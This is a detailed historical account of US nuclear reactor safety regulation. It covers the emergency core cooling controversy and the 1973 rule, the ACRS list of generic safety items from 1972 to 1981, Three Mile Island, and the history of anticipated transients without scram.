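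Each part of the programme fell behind. The change of purpose almost stopped construction for two years. The contractor, Phillips Petroleum, managed the work badly, and the AEC required the test reactor to meet strict quality standards. The AEC was also moving money to breeder reactors, and its spending on light-water safety research fell from more than $30 million a year in the mid-1960s to about $23 million between 1968 and 1971. The AEC had expected to run the meltdown test in early 1969. By 1970 it expected the main nuclear tests in late 1974, and it was licensing large reactors in the meantime.

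Manufacturers thought they didn't need the test results. Theodore Rockwell, who led an industry group on safety research, objected to tests in which a big pipe breaks in two instantly, because "things don't break that way". The committee wanted to know how much room for error the cooling systems had, and Rockwell's view of how pipes break couldn't settle that, though he may well have been right. The committee's executive secretary, Raymond Fraley, wrote in 1967, "Hopefully there is considerable margin but this has yet to be proven."

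### The nine-inch core

In November and December 1970, researchers at the Idaho site ran four of the preliminary tests, which they called semiscale. Their core was nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor, and electric heaters simulated decay heat. They heated the core, let the water escape through a break and then injected emergency water. The escaping steam kept the emergency water away from the core, and about 90 percent of that water flowed out through the same break. The researchers reported "little or no cooling by the emergency coolant".

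The rig was a poor copy of a reactor. A commercial PWR had two to four loops of piping, so water that couldn't get in through the broken loop might reach the core through another. The rig had only one loop, so the water could more easily flow straight out of the break. The tests therefore couldn't show that 90 percent of the emergency water would miss the core at Indian Point.

The Idaho tests cast doubt on the engineers' methods of calculation. Nobody could test the emergency cooling of a full-sized reactor by breaking its largest pipe, so the claim that the cooling would work depended on computer programs. The same kind of analysis had not predicted what happened in Idaho. A scientist who worked on the tests still felt fairly sure that water would flood a real core, but admitted that "we can't quantify the margin of safety we have".

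Oak Ridge researchers found more problems when they heated zirconium cladding, the tubes that hold the fuel. Hot cladding can swell and block the flow of cooling water. Industry tests had suggested it would swell by no more than 60 percent, but the Oak Ridge tests suggested it could swell by more than 100 percent. Hot zirconium also reacts with steam, which releases heat and hydrogen and leaves the metal brittle. If brittle cladding shatters, the fuel can collapse into a heap that water can't flow through. Manufacturers had said the cladding would withstand temperatures up to 2,700 degrees Fahrenheit, but at Oak Ridge it became significantly brittle after two minutes at 2,500 degrees, or 35 minutes at 1,950.

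Harold Price, the head of the staff, assigned the cooling problem to a group of senior engineers under Stephen Hanauer, a former committee chairman. Hanauer learned that the Idaho researchers had already taken the rig apart to build a better one, that there was no money to put the old one back together, and that eight of the twelve people on the supporting tests were about to lose their jobs. He asked, "Where else are we in trouble and don't know it?"

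The AEC tried to keep the results to itself and at first didn't even tell Congress's Joint Committee. The *Washington Post* put the story on its front page on 26 May 1971.

### The interim criteria

In June 1971, before Hanauer's group had finished, the AEC issued interim criteria for every light-water plant, effective at once. A utility had to show by calculation that after a loss-of-coolant accident its cladding would stay below 2,300 degrees, that no more than 1 percent of the cladding would react with water or steam, and that the emergency water would cool the cladding before it became brittle. Because of the semiscale tests, the calculation also had to assume that all the emergency water injected while the reactor was emptying would miss the core. This assumption excluded a quarter to a third of the total supply.

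A plant that failed the calculation could run at lower power, since a cooler core is easier to protect. The AEC expected power to fall by 7 or 8 percent at two reactors in Florida and by 2 percent at Indian Point 2. It gave plants licensed before 1968, which had only rudimentary emergency cooling, until July 1974 to improve it.

Nobody could properly interpret the test, so it was sensible to assume that the water would be lost. That assumption protected the public whether or not the rig was realistic. The temperature limit had less support. William Cottrell, who directed nuclear safety research at Oak Ridge, told the AEC that his staff doubted whether a limit of 2,300 degrees would always keep the cladding from becoming brittle. Walker concludes that the AEC hurried mainly for political reasons. It had more than fifty applications under review, and hearings before the Joint Committee were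 about to start.

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards accepted the criteria as "an interim solution only". Its *Report on Interim Acceptance Criteria for Emergency Core Cooling Systems* (7 January 1972) described some provisions as clearly cautious and others as perhaps not. On balance, the committee thought the criteria were cautious enough for a limited time and for plants like those it had already reviewed, but it still wanted a separate review of how well each plant met them.

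The members worried that the approved calculations would help a utility pass a review without helping anyone design better cooling. They asked for practical improvements in every future application, even if the plant would pass without them. For example, they wanted designs that eliminated steam binding, in which steam trapped in the piping pushes back against the rising emergency water. A month later, in its *Report on Water Reactor Safety Research* (1972), the committee again urged that research on loss-of-coolant accidents get high priority.

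### One hearing instead of many

In most licensing cases, objectors could challenge a plant only at its own hearing, so they raised emergency cooling there. The Union of Concerned Scientists was opposing an operating licence for the Pilgrim plant in Massachusetts when, in July 1971, it published a report that called emergency cooling systems "likely to fail". The report had no new data and relied heavily on the semiscale tests. Those tests modelled a pressurised-water reactor and applied only partly to a boiling-water reactor like Pilgrim, but the doubts they raised about the engineers' calculations weren't specific to any one plant.

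The AEC had hoped the interim criteria would reassure its licensing boards. But in December 1971 the board for Indian Point 2 announced that it lacked enough information to grant a licence, given the doubts about emergency cooling and the criteria. Other boards could now expect the same argument. The same experts might have to give the same testimony at dozens of hearings, and different boards might reach different conclusions about nearly identical equipment.

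In late November the AEC had already ordered a single public hearing, docket RM-50-1, on whether to keep the interim criteria or replace them. Making a general rule didn't normally involve questioning witnesses, but the AEC added some procedures used in trials as an experiment. Participants could question one another's experts and ask for the documents behind their testimony.

The hearing opened in January 1972. By the following April it had run for 122 days and produced a transcript of more than 22,000 pages, according to the Atomic Energy Commission's *Concluding Statement of Position of the Regulatory Staff* (1973). The seven main participants included reactor manufacturers and a group of objectors called the Consolidated National Intervenors. The objectors had more than 50 days for their questions. The staff put forward thirteen witnesses of its own, five from Oak Ridge and seven from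 Aerojet Nuclear, the contractor in Idaho. Some of the laboratory witnesses disagreed with parts of the staff's position, at least at first. Two staff members who largely disagreed with it also gave their views.

The staff was a party to the case, which makes its praise for the hearing's openness somewhat less reliable. Still, the participants received more than 50,000 pages of documents, including internal memoranda that the AEC could have withheld. A group opposing one plant would have struggled to get so much material or to spend 50 days questioning witnesses about it.

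The hearing was also narrower than the objectors wanted, because they could not argue about what might cause a loss-of-coolant accident or how likely one was. The staff reasoned that a rule about emergency cooling assumes a pipe has already broken. That assumption makes sense for deciding how hot the cladding may get, but less sense for deciding whether the pumps will run, because an earthquake that breaks a pipe could damage the pumps too. In 1966, the committee had raised the possibility of related failures.

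### The committee answers in writing

The objectors wanted all fifteen members of the committee to testify. The committee refused, telling the AEC in *ACRS Participation in Rule-Making Hearing* (1972) that the public should receive its advice only in written consensus reports. The AEC agreed but let the objectors submit written questions. They sent 86, the hearing board allowed 18 in whole or in part, and the committee answered 17 under oath in October.

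The answers from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (1972) were more candid than its usual letters. The FLECHT tests, run by industry and the AEC, measured only how heat passed from hot rods to water or steam during part of the accident. The committee said they did not demonstrate that emergency cooling worked. It also listed more than a dozen parts of the approved calculations that nobody had proven to be cautious, including the treatment of decay heat, the flow out of the break and the distribution of the injected water.

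It also agreed that one number in the calculations was arbitrary. Engineers estimated the flow through the hottest part of the core by multiplying the average flow by 0.8. The committee thought the right factor might be higher or lower, depending on conditions.

The objectors then asked whether anyone could establish that a whole calculation was cautious without measuring the uncertainty in its parts. The committee answered that no one could, at least not by formal computation. It still found "reasonable assurance" that current reactors could operate without undue risk.

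The two positions are compatible, but the second depends on judgment. The calculations assumed that the largest pipe broke completely and that none of the early emergency water reached the core. Those assumptions probably outweighed errors elsewhere, but nobody could say by how much. The objectors were therefore right that the AEC hadn't measured its margin of safety, though they hadn't shown that there was no margin.

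### The rule of December 1973

The staff proposed stricter criteria in April 1973. The committee accepted them that September in its *Report on Acceptance Criteria for Emergency Core Cooling Systems* (1973), where it wrote that the staff's position should remain "a living document" open to new evidence. The commissioners issued the final rule on 28 December. The rule, section 50.46 of title 10 in the Code of Federal Regulations, limits the results a utility may calculate for a loss-of-coolant accident.

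| Result of the calculation | Interim criteria, 1971 | Final rule, 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest cladding temperature | 2,300 °F | 2,200 °F |
| Deepest oxidation of the cladding | No separate limit | 17 percent of its thickness |
| Reaction of cladding with water or steam | 1 percent of the cladding | Hydrogen from no more than 1 percent of the cladding |
| Shape of the core | Water can still cool it | Water can still cool it |
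| Long-term cooling | Required | Required |

The oxidation limit corrected a weakness that the Oak Ridge tests had exposed. Cladding becomes brittle because of how long it stays hot as well as how hot it gets, so a temperature limit alone can't prevent it. For cladding at a steady temperature, the equation that the rule prescribes has this form:

w² = A × t × e^(−B/T)

Here w is the amount of metal that has reacted per unit of surface area, t is the time, T is the absolute temperature, and A and B are constants, with B about 22,900 kelvin. At 2,500 degrees Fahrenheit, w² grows about 24 times as fast as at 1,950. In the Oak Ridge tests, the cooler cladding took 17.5 times as long to become brittle. By this equation, it had lost only about 15 percent less metal than the hotter cladding. Oxidation is therefore a reasonable single measure of the combined effect of time and heat. The lower temperature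 limit also helps, because cladding takes about 75 percent longer to oxidize to a given depth at 2,200 degrees than at 2,300.

The limits would be of little use if each manufacturer chose its own calculation method, so the AEC added Appendix K, which prescribes much of the method. Engineers have to consider breaks up to the complete severing of the largest pipe, along with the most damaging single failure in the emergency equipment. In a PWR, they have to treat emergency water as lost if it enters while escaping steam would carry it out of the break. They also have to account for swollen and burst cladding. The staff had also proposed replacing the arbitrary factor of 0.8 with a calculation of the flow through the hot region.

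Engineers must also assume that the reactor was running at 102 percent of its licensed power, and that it gives off 20 percent more decay heat than the standard figures of the time. Together these raise the decay heat by about 22 percent:

1.02 × 1.20 = 1.224

At Indian Point 2, decay heat of 7 percent would be about 193 megawatts at the moment of shutdown. The two additions raise the heat that the emergency water has to remove to about 236 megawatts.

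The hearing affected the rule. The staff drew the lower temperature and the oxidation limit from evidence in the hearing record, although the interim criteria had already mentioned that a single temperature limit might not last. The objectors' argument for shutting down plants was much less successful. Ralph Nader and Friends of the Earth sued in 1973 over 20 plants that the AEC had licensed under the interim criteria (Environmental Law Reporter, *Injunction Sought Against Operation of 20 Nuclear Power Plants*, 1973). In May 1975 a federal appeals court upheld the AEC's refusal to close those plants or reduce their power (Environmental Law Reporter, *Nader v. NRC*, 1975).

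### What LOFT found

Researchers ran the first LOFT test with a nuclear core in December 1978, five years after the AEC issued the rule. They simulated a break in a large pipe, and the emergency water cooled the core. The cladding stayed well below 2,200 degrees, partly because water rewetted it early in the accident. Appendix K doesn't let engineers assume that early return to efficient cooling, so the test was good evidence that the prescribed calculation overstated the danger in this respect.

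LOFT provided much better evidence than the semiscale tests because it had real fuel and a working emergency system. But its reactor produced only about one fifty-fifth as much heat as Indian Point 2. Some committee members had doubted years earlier that its results would apply to large reactors, and engineers still needed calculations to scale the results up.

In 1988 the NRC amended the rule to allow a second method. A utility could keep using Appendix K, or it could calculate the accident's most realistic course, estimate the uncertainty, and show that the plant would very probably stay within the limits, which did not change. The NRC's *Item D-2*, an entry in its catalogue of shared safety issues, mentions a draft guide to acceptable ways of estimating the uncertainty. In 1972 the objectors had asked the committee whether anyone had measured the uncertainty in these calculations. The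 NRC now had a method for doing so, and utilities had a reason to use it, because a smaller and better-known margin could let them run a reactor at higher power.

### Current plants and future plants

The committee's first list of shared problems, in December 1972, had a single entry for the capability of emergency cooling, marked as pending. In February 1974 the ACRS split the entry in two. It counted the problem as resolved for current and older plants because of the new rule, but added that "acceptable detailed implementation remains to be developed". The AEC had set the requirements, but the manufacturers still had to produce calculations that met Appendix K. ACRS subcommittees met all four manufacturers in the spring of 1974, and the ACRS later concluded that their methods would conform once the manufacturers made the changes the staff required.

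The committee left the problem open for future plants. In 1973 it had asked for significantly better emergency cooling in any reactor whose owner had applied after 7 January 1972, the date of its letter on the interim criteria. It suggested, among other things, providing so much water, by such varied means, that reviewers could judge the system without complicated calculations. This would have made the computer programs that had caused so much trouble less important, whereas the rule mostly made utilities use them more carefully.

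*Item D-2* covers the committee's recommendation that the staff look into more varied emergency cooling for future plants. The NRC eventually dropped the item without creating a separate requirement. It reasoned that tests and analysis had shown the existing requirements to be satisfactory, that risk studies of existing plants hadn't found emergency cooling to be a major contributor to risk, and that reviewers would look for weaknesses in each new design under its policy on severe accidents.

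## The committee's list of generic items, 1972 to 1981

On 18 December 1972, the committee sent the AEC's chairman, James Schlesinger, a list of 47 shared problems, including emergency cooling. The list separated the problems the committee considered settled from those it didn't.

### The stock paragraph

Until then, the committee had usually dealt with older shared problems in a one-sentence paragraph that it repeated from letter to letter. The committee mentioned "other problems relating to large water reactors" that it and the staff had identified and "cited in previous reports", and left the staff and the applicant to deal with them "as suitable approaches are developed".

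The ACRS told Schlesinger that this paragraph let it stress problems that were new or especially important without listing all the others. This was a sensible way to keep its letters short, but the paragraph didn't name any of the problems. Someone living near a proposed plant would have had to read the committee's letters on other plants and guess which warnings still applied. The paragraph also set no deadline. Its wording later became an issue in court.

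### Twenty-five settled problems

The committee called a shared problem a "generic item" if it affected one type of light-water reactor or all types, and if the committee had cited it in a letter. The second condition left some known problems off the list. In its third report, the committee warned readers not to treat the list as complete, because the staff might have items of its own.

In 1972 the committee counted 25 of the 47 items as resolved and noted what had settled each one. For 13 of them it was mainly a safety guide, in which the AEC described a method its staff would accept. Safety Guide 7, for example, dealt with hydrogen after a loss-of-coolant accident. A guide isn't binding the way a regulation is, and a utility can propose another method.

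The committee settled three items based at least partly on federal regulations, including quality assurance, which the AEC had covered in an appendix to its licensing rules. It settled three more based on the ASME code alone, including regular inspection of the reactor vessel and coolant piping, and another based on a guide to planning startup tests. It dropped its concern about the jet pumps that circulate water in a BWR after tests and operating experience at Dresden 2 and 3.

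The last four items rested only on positions that the committee and the staff had agreed on. One required a plant to store enough diesel fuel to run its emergency generators for seven days. Another concerned the safety of running one reactor while the one next to it was still being built. The committee listed this item as resolved although nobody had yet written the position down. It repeated the note "Position will be prepared" in its next three reports, the last in April 1976. By November 1977 it could cite published guides.

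### Twenty-two open ones

The 22 pending items were open for different reasons. Thermal shock to the pressure vessel needed test data that didn't exist yet. Another item was whether a broken pipe could make a BWR's circulation pumps spin too fast and fly apart. Manufacturers had already written their reports on this, and the committee noted only that it and the staff had to decide.

The committee wasn't sure that some items needed any action. One of these was a proposal to scram a reactor automatically in a strong earthquake. If the shaking then broke a pipe, a reactor that had shut down several seconds earlier would be much easier to cool. Opponents wanted power stations to keep running after an earthquake because other places, including other plants, might need the electricity. The committee asked for studies of whether the idea was worth adopting.

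The committee said that it and the staff would consider each pending item "on a case-by-case basis" until the committee settled it for all plants. By 1977, the staff routinely described the status of the relevant items in its safety evaluation of each plant, and the committee, in its own letter, named the ones it thought mattered.

So an open item didn't hold up a licence by itself. The alternative was to stop licensing for the many years it would have taken to clear the list. The rule avoided that, but it sent each shared problem back to the plant reviews that had failed to settle it. When the committee issued its seventh and last report in March 1979, 10 of the original 22 items were still wholly or partly open.

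### What "resolved" meant

In 1972 the committee defined "resolved" to mean that it and the AEC's licensing staff had reached "a specific conclusion or policy decision". A resolved item satisfied the committee "in a generic sense", but individual plants might still face different requirements, depending on their sites and on when the AEC had authorised their construction. The authorisation date mattered most for backfits, the changes that a regulator demands at a plant that is already licensed or built.

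The committee kept qualifying what it meant by "resolved". In February 1974 it added that the word didn't mean that experience had been satisfactory. In April 1976 it explained that it had resolved some items, such as the failure of a reactor to shut down in an emergency, only "in an administrative sense", with the technical evaluation and the work at the plants still to come. It had resolved others only in part. For example, it had accepted the existing ways of finding leaks in the cooling system but still wanted better ones.

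The committee was open about all this, but it called a problem "resolved" whether the outcome was a binding regulation, a piece of advice, or an unwritten agreement. Only someone who read the covering letter closely would know that a resolved problem might still exist at every operating plant.

### Seven reports

The committee updated the list six times. In the table, the February 1977 figures are worked back from the November 1977 report, and the March 1979 figures come from a later memo by a member of the committee's staff. The totals don't always follow from the other two columns because the committee sometimes split one item into two or merged two into one.

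| Report | Newly resolved | Newly added | Total resolved | Total pending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 1972 | – | – | 25 | 22 |
| February 1974 | 5 | 11 | 30 | 29 |
| March 1975 | 7 | 5 | 37 | 27 |
| April 1976 | 4 | 8 | 41 | 31 |
| February 1977 | 4 | 2 | 45 | 30 |
| November 1977 | 3 | 1 | 48 | 28 |
| March 1979 | 4 | 0 | 52 | 25 |

Between the first report and the last, the committee resolved 27 items and added 27. The number of resolved items doubled, while the backlog hardly changed. This isn't necessarily a bad record, because a regulator that keeps looking will keep finding problems. Many of the additions came from new designs, such as General Electric's latest containment, or from trouble at operating plants, such as cracks in the pipes of boiling water reactors.

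The notes beside the older items reflect worse on the committee and the staff. In 1972 the committee wrote that the use of sprays to wash radioactive material out of the containment air was well documented and needed "review and evaluation". It used the same words in November 1977. It also wrote in 1972 that turbine failures had been evaluated "for past 16 years", and the figure was still 16 nearly five years later.

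### Nine disagreements with the staff

By 1976 people were asking the committee what some of its items meant, so in the April report it added a short description of each item that was unresolved or had been unresolved a year earlier.

The entry on turbines shows why this helped. A steam turbine that bursts can throw heavy pieces of its discs through a wall. The committee divided the problem into three questions, which amount to this calculation:

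chance of damage = chance of bursting × chance of a hit × chance of breaking through

Past failures put the first number, the chance of a turbine bursting, at about one in 10,000. Industry claimed that better materials and designs had made it much lower, but the committee kept the older figure. That number could be settled once for all plants, but the second, the chance of a hit, had to be worked out for each plant because it depended on the layout. A turbine pointing the wrong way can throw fragments straight at the reactor's safety equipment. Nobody knew the third number, because most formulas for how missiles penetrate walls didn't fit large, jagged pieces of steel.

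In the same report the committee listed nine items that the staff considered resolved but the committee did not. It objected that the staff hadn't adequately documented its conclusions and that the committee hadn't approved them. This was a little inconsistent, because the committee had itself accepted an unwritten position as resolving an item since 1972.

The committee's resistance produced some results. By November 1977 it had accepted resolutions for four of the nine items and part of a fifth. One of the four concerned a control rod dropping out of the core of a boiling water reactor (BWR). The committee had wanted more precise calculations, possibly in three dimensions. It closed the item after the staff reviewed the accident and explained in a memo why the consequences wouldn't be severe. The other four items, including containment sprays and the earthquake scram, were still pending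 in March 1979.

### Failures that share a cause

Another of the nine was "common mode failures", a name the committee decided in 1976 was misleading. Engineers had come to use the term for identical parts that fail together because they work in identical conditions. The usual remedy was to install different kinds of equipment for the same job, so one defect couldn't disable all of it.

Besides failures of identical parts, the committee worried that one failure could cause another, or that a single fault could disable several systems at once. It renamed the item "non-random multiple failures" to include these cases. Designers normally followed the single-failure criterion, which requires a safety system to work even if any one part of it fails. Designers couldn't use it to predict how often several parts would fail together.

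An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose a plant has two emergency generators, and each fails to start one time in 100. If the failures are unrelated, the chance that both fail is:

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

Now suppose that one in ten of those failures comes from a cause that stops both machines, such as contaminated fuel. The chance that both fail becomes:

(0.01 × 0.1) + (0.009 × 0.009) ≈ 0.0011

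That is about eleven times as high. Adding a third generator that runs on the same fuel would hardly help. Using different kinds of equipment does not always help either. In another new entry, on fire protection, the committee pointed out that one fire can damage both the spares and the alternatives when vital systems are close together.

These failures are also hard to find in a review. The committee noted that designers don't usually build in such a weakness knowingly, so it won't be marked on the drawings. The committee asked for methods of detecting shared causes of failure in every important safety system.

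The item on "multiple failures" was too broad for anyone to complete. In November 1977 the ACRS divided it into three parts, with room to add more: the scram systems, the supply of alternating current, and the supply of direct current. Engineers could eventually finish work on something as specific as a plant's batteries. The staff had given the general problem a low priority, but it had tasks in its top category for each of the three systems.

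### Ranking the items

The committee also ranked its pending items for the first time in the November 1977 report, after people asked which ones should come first. It borrowed the staff's four categories:

- **A:** an item deserving early attention because settling it could make the public significantly safer or significantly affect licensing
- **B:** an item important to safety but less urgent or less serious
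- **C:** an item with little direct safety significance that might improve technical understanding or the licensing process
- **D:** an item not worth spending people or money on

An item could be in Category A, the top category, because it was dangerous or because it was holding up licences, and the letter alone doesn't show which.

In its report to Congress that January, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1978) reprinted the committee's sixth report with an index to the matching staff tasks, so readers could compare the committee's grades with the staff's. Of the 25 items still pending in March 1979, 20 had a single grade from each. The committee and the staff agreed on 12 of these and differed on eight.

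| Item | Committee | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency cooling for future plants | A | D |
| Soil-structure interaction | C | A |
| Vessel supports | B | A |
| Computer-based protection systems | B | A |
| Decontamination of reactors | B | A |
| Fuel in abnormal conditions | A | B |
| Containment sprays | B | C |
| Scram in an earthquake | C | D |

Soil-structure interaction is the way the ground and a building affect each other's movement in an earthquake. Engineers need to understand it to decide how much shaking a foundation must withstand. The committee had only just added the item and gave it a C. The staff handled it under a wider task on earthquake design, which may explain much of the difference. The item on vessel supports concerned whether a sudden break in a large pipe could push a PWR's vessel sideways hard enough to damage its supports. The committee thought this important but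 not urgent, while the staff wanted an early answer.

The committee and the staff disagreed most about cooling in future plants. The committee still wanted new designs, but the staff thought the subject wasn't worth the money.

In December 1978 a subcommittee met in Washington to go through the sixth report. According to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Notice of Meeting* (1978), members of the public could make statements there. The committee left the priorities out of its seventh report, dated 21 March 1979.

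### After Three Mile Island

One week later, a PWR at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost cooling water and part of its core melted. The accident tested several items that the committee had marked as resolved.

One item was "instrumentation to follow the course of an accident". The committee wanted instruments that would show operators what was happening soon enough for them to act, with scales that went high enough to measure the worst releases. The item was pending in 1972, and the committee closed it in February 1977 because the NRC had issued a revised guide. In July 1979 the committee's chairman, Max Carbon, wrote to Mitchell Rogovin, who was directing an NRC inquiry into the Three Mile Island accident, that the committee thought the response to this problem "has not been adequate". As far as the committee knew, no operating plant had put the guide into effect.

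The committee's own ranking also looked bad. In November 1977 the committee had given instruments for detecting severe fuel failure a C, which meant little direct safety significance, and the staff had no task for them. Sixteen months later the fuel at Three Mile Island failed severely. The committee's judgment was wrong, although a single accident is a harsh test of a priority list, since something on it always has to come last.

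In September 1979 the committee went back through all 77 items in its seventh report. *Status of Generic Items* (Major, 1980), a memo by an engineer on the committee's staff, lists the results. The committee saw no need to do anything about 21 of the 52 resolved items. It assigned follow-up to the other 31, ranging from a quick look by a consultant to a new review by a subcommittee. The entries for ten of those 31 cite Three Mile Island.

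Hydrogen was one of the ten. Hot cladding reacts with steam to produce hydrogen, which can burn or explode. The committee had resolved this problem by assuming that emergency cooling, the solution to a different problem, would stop the reaction. The NRC's guidance had estimated the amount of hydrogen on the same assumption. At Three Mile Island the operators had cut back the emergency cooling, and the core produced far more hydrogen than the guidance allowed for.

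The guides on emergency power covered the design of the equipment, but the item went back for review because the committee was now worried about losing direct current, or losing the outside supply and the plant's own generators at the same time. It also wondered about older plants that were exempt from the newer requirements. For the first item on the 1972 list, a subcommittee was to find out whether all plants complied with Safety Guide 1, which was meant to ensure enough pressure at the inlets of the emergency cooling pumps.

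Some of the old answers held up when they were re-examined. A consultant, Zudans, reviewed whether the shield around a reactor vessel could withstand a pipe breaking beside it. He found several shortcomings in the calculations but judged the shield strong enough.

The accident also left fewer people to work on the list, because the NRC moved staff from its Category A items to a new plan of action for Three Mile Island. Major expected only the NRC's formal unresolved safety issues to get any attention until this work slowed down.

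In January 1980 a committee member, Paul Shewmon, wrote a letter titled "When Is An Unresolved Safety Issue Resolved?" He was writing about the toughness of vessel steel, but Major thought the question applied to every item. For accident instruments, the answer depended on the test used. The committee and the staff had agreed what to do, and the NRC had published a guide, but the instruments weren't in the plants. The committee had been counting an item as resolved once the NRC published a guide. Waiting until the equipment was installed would have kept many more items open and made the list more useful to anyone who wanted to know how safe the plants were. It would also have required the committee to track the work at each plant, which fifteen part-time members couldn't do.

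### The end of the list

In June 1980 Chester Siess, who had signed the first list as chairman in 1972, proposed combining the committee's list with the staff's. The committee could then follow the staff's progress and review each solution as it arrived, and would no longer have what Major called the "chore" of writing its own reports.

On 11 March 1981, the committee agreed with the staff that it would stop keeping its own list and stop referring to it in letters about plants. Six days later, it told the NRC's chairman, Joseph Hendrie, explaining that the staff's work on shared problems had become more formal, partly because Congress now required it. The committee would still suggest new items from time to time and expected to review the solutions.

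The merger had advantages. The staff had engineers and a budget, while the committee could only record a problem and ask about it again the next year. The staff's list was also more complete. It included a problem from the licensing of the North Anna plant in Virginia, where reviewers questioned whether the steel supports for large components might crack. Other PWRs used similar material. The committee's list had no item for this problem or for one of General Electric's three main containment designs.

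The committee told Hendrie that its priorities "closely parallel" the staff's. This was fair for most items, on which the two sides agreed or were one grade apart, but not for emergency cooling for future plants, an item the NRC later dropped. In 1966 the committee had recommended that the staff thoroughly review every operating reactor every ten years. That item was still open when the list ended, and a programme for older reactors was, in Major's words, "as close as the Staff has come" to such a review.

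The committee could still object to a solution it found weak, but it gave up a regular public record of its disagreements with the staff. In 1976 that record named nine problems that the staff had declared settled and the committee had not. After 1981 a reader would have to look for such disagreements in separate letters, as when the committee used the stock paragraph.

The Project on Government Oversight's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) accuses the NRC of letting reactors run for years with known, shared flaws, even after it had declared the issues resolved. The watchdog group was campaigning against the NRC, but its complaint closely resembles what Carbon told Rogovin in 1979. The committee was still keeping its own list then and had marked the accident instruments as resolved, so a second list was not enough to get equipment installed.

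## Failure of the emergency shutdown, marked resolved before it was settled

In February 1974 the committee moved "anticipated transients without scram" to its list of resolved items. The NRC didn't issue a rule on the problem until June 1984, after scram systems had failed at two American plants.

An anticipated transient is an upset that operators expect during a plant's life, such as a stopped feedwater pump, a turbine trip or a loss of outside power. The NRC staff report *Anticipated Transients Without Scram for Light Water Reactors* (1978) puts the average at about ten per year in a reactor's first five years. Normally the control rods go in and the upset is over within moments, but the committee worried that the rods might fail to go in.

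### When the rods stay out

If a PWR loses its feedwater, the water that boils in the steam generators, and does not scram, the core keeps producing power and the steam generators run nearly dry in less than two minutes. The coolant then heats up and expands, and its pressure climbs steeply from its normal level of about 2,250 pounds per square inch.

The NRC's *Regulatory Effectiveness of the Anticipated Transient Without Scram Rule* (2003) gives the pressure limit as 3,200 pounds per square inch. Above it, valves may deform so badly that emergency water can't get in, or steam generator tubes may burst and let coolant bypass the containment. In estimates from 1983, if operators did nothing, a plant would pass the limit in 47 to 100 seconds, depending on who made the reactor.

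Hotter water slows neutrons less effectively, so fission weakens as the coolant heats up, which usually helps hold down the pressure. But this effect is smaller early in a fuel cycle, and for part of that time it may be too small to keep the pressure below the limit.

In a BWR, the containment may fail first. If the main steam lines close, the steam goes through relief valves into a large pool of water inside the containment. Stopping the pumps that circulate water through the core cuts the power to about 30 percent, but the remaining steam heats the pool. As the pool nears boiling, it condenses steam less well and the containment pressure rises. To keep the pool below 200 degrees Fahrenheit, operators would have to start injecting water containing boron, which absorbs neutrons, within about two minutes. They would have about 17 minutes if some of the steam could still reach the plant's condenser.

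### Epler's warning

In December 1967, the committee told the AEC staff that the design of the protection system, which triggers a scram (an emergency shutdown), was "unsatisfactory". Lochbaum reports this in *When Never Isn't Quite Long Enough* (2015), citing a history by committee member David Okrent. Another member, Stephen Hanauer, had been arguing that plants shouldn't use the same instruments to control a reactor and to shut it down in an emergency.

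Lochbaum (2018) reports in *Anticipated Transient Without Scram* that in February 1969 E. P. Epler, a consultant to the committee, described a broader danger. A single cause could disable the whole protection system, and the reactor would then fail to scram at the next ordinary upset.

Suppose either of two channels can trigger a scram, and each fails once in 1,000 demands. If their failures are independent, both fail once in a million demands. If a tenth of each channel's failures come from a cause that disables both, the chance becomes:

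(0.001 × 0.1) + (0.0009 × 0.0009) ≈ 0.0001

This is about one in 10,000, or 100 times as high. Common causes matter more when the individual parts are more reliable. The two emergency generators were less reliable, so the same share of common causes made them only about eleven times as likely to fail together.

An earlier problem at the Kahl reactor in Germany had shown how this could happen. The owner replaced all the relays in the scram system. Electric coils held the relay contacts closed, and a scram signal cut power to the coils so that the contacts would open. Engineers called this design "fail-safe" because a power failure would also cause a scram. But the relay manufacturer had moved to a new factory, where it didn't cure a protective coating properly. Heat from the coils hardened the coating and stuck the contacts together.

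The relays had passed a test before the reactor restarted. A routine test about two weeks later showed that all of them had failed. Workers at Monticello, in Minnesota, found the same fault in some of their relays before that plant began operating.

### A decision that didn't last

The committee took up Epler's point quickly. In May 1969 it asked for studies of how to prevent such failures and how to make their consequences tolerable. By September 1970, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #106*, it expected serious accidents of this kind at an "unacceptably high rate" once many reactors were running. The manufacturers studied the question for the AEC staff and concluded that the chance of such a failure was negligible, but that the resulting pressure could break the reactor vessel or its piping.

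The staff published its position in a September 1973 report, WASH-1270. WASH-1270 argued that scram systems had to be extraordinarily reliable, because upsets were common and the number of reactors was growing. It said nobody could easily verify that the systems were that reliable, though it didn't claim they were unreliable. Reactors whose owners applied after 1 October 1976 would need a second, different shutdown system. Reactors with applications from early 1968 up to that date would need whatever changes made a failed scram tolerable.

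The committee had agreed to this position in April 1973, and on that basis it marked the item as resolved. In the same letter, it left "common mode failures", the most likely cause of the accident, pending because the AEC still had to set requirements for using different kinds of components.

The staff and the committee soon decided that future plants didn't need the second shutdown system after all, because measures to limit the consequences would be enough. The staff then spent years arguing with manufacturers over how to calculate those consequences. In November 1977 the ACRS still described the item as resolved "in an administrative sense", while the staff listed the same problem as unresolved safety issue A-9. Meanwhile, Okrent wrote, new reactors received construction permits "without incorporation of mitigating features".

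The committee's "resolved" label was accurate under its own definition, because the committee and the staff had reached a policy decision. But the utilities and manufacturers, who would have to pay for the changes, hadn't accepted that decision.

### Who had to prove it

Industry's position was that scrams almost never fail, so plants didn't need to be designed for the possibility. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the utilities' research organization, made the statistical case. Its estimate and the two by the government's staff differed mainly in what they counted:

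| Estimate | Experience counted | Failures counted | Chance of failure per demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPRI | About 110,000 demands, including naval reactors | 0 | 3 in a million |
| AEC staff, 1973 | About 1,600 reactor-years, including naval reactors | 2 | 69 in a million |
| NRC staff, 1978 | Nearly 700 reactor-years at commercial light-water plants | 1 | 110 in a million |

EPRI left out Kahl because the manufacturer had corrected the fault. The NRC staff answered with an example. Suppose a system can fail in ten ways, each occurring once in 10,000 reactor-years. One of them will probably appear within the first 1,000 reactor-years, and fixing it removes only a tenth of the risk. This is a good answer because nobody knew how many other hidden faults there were.

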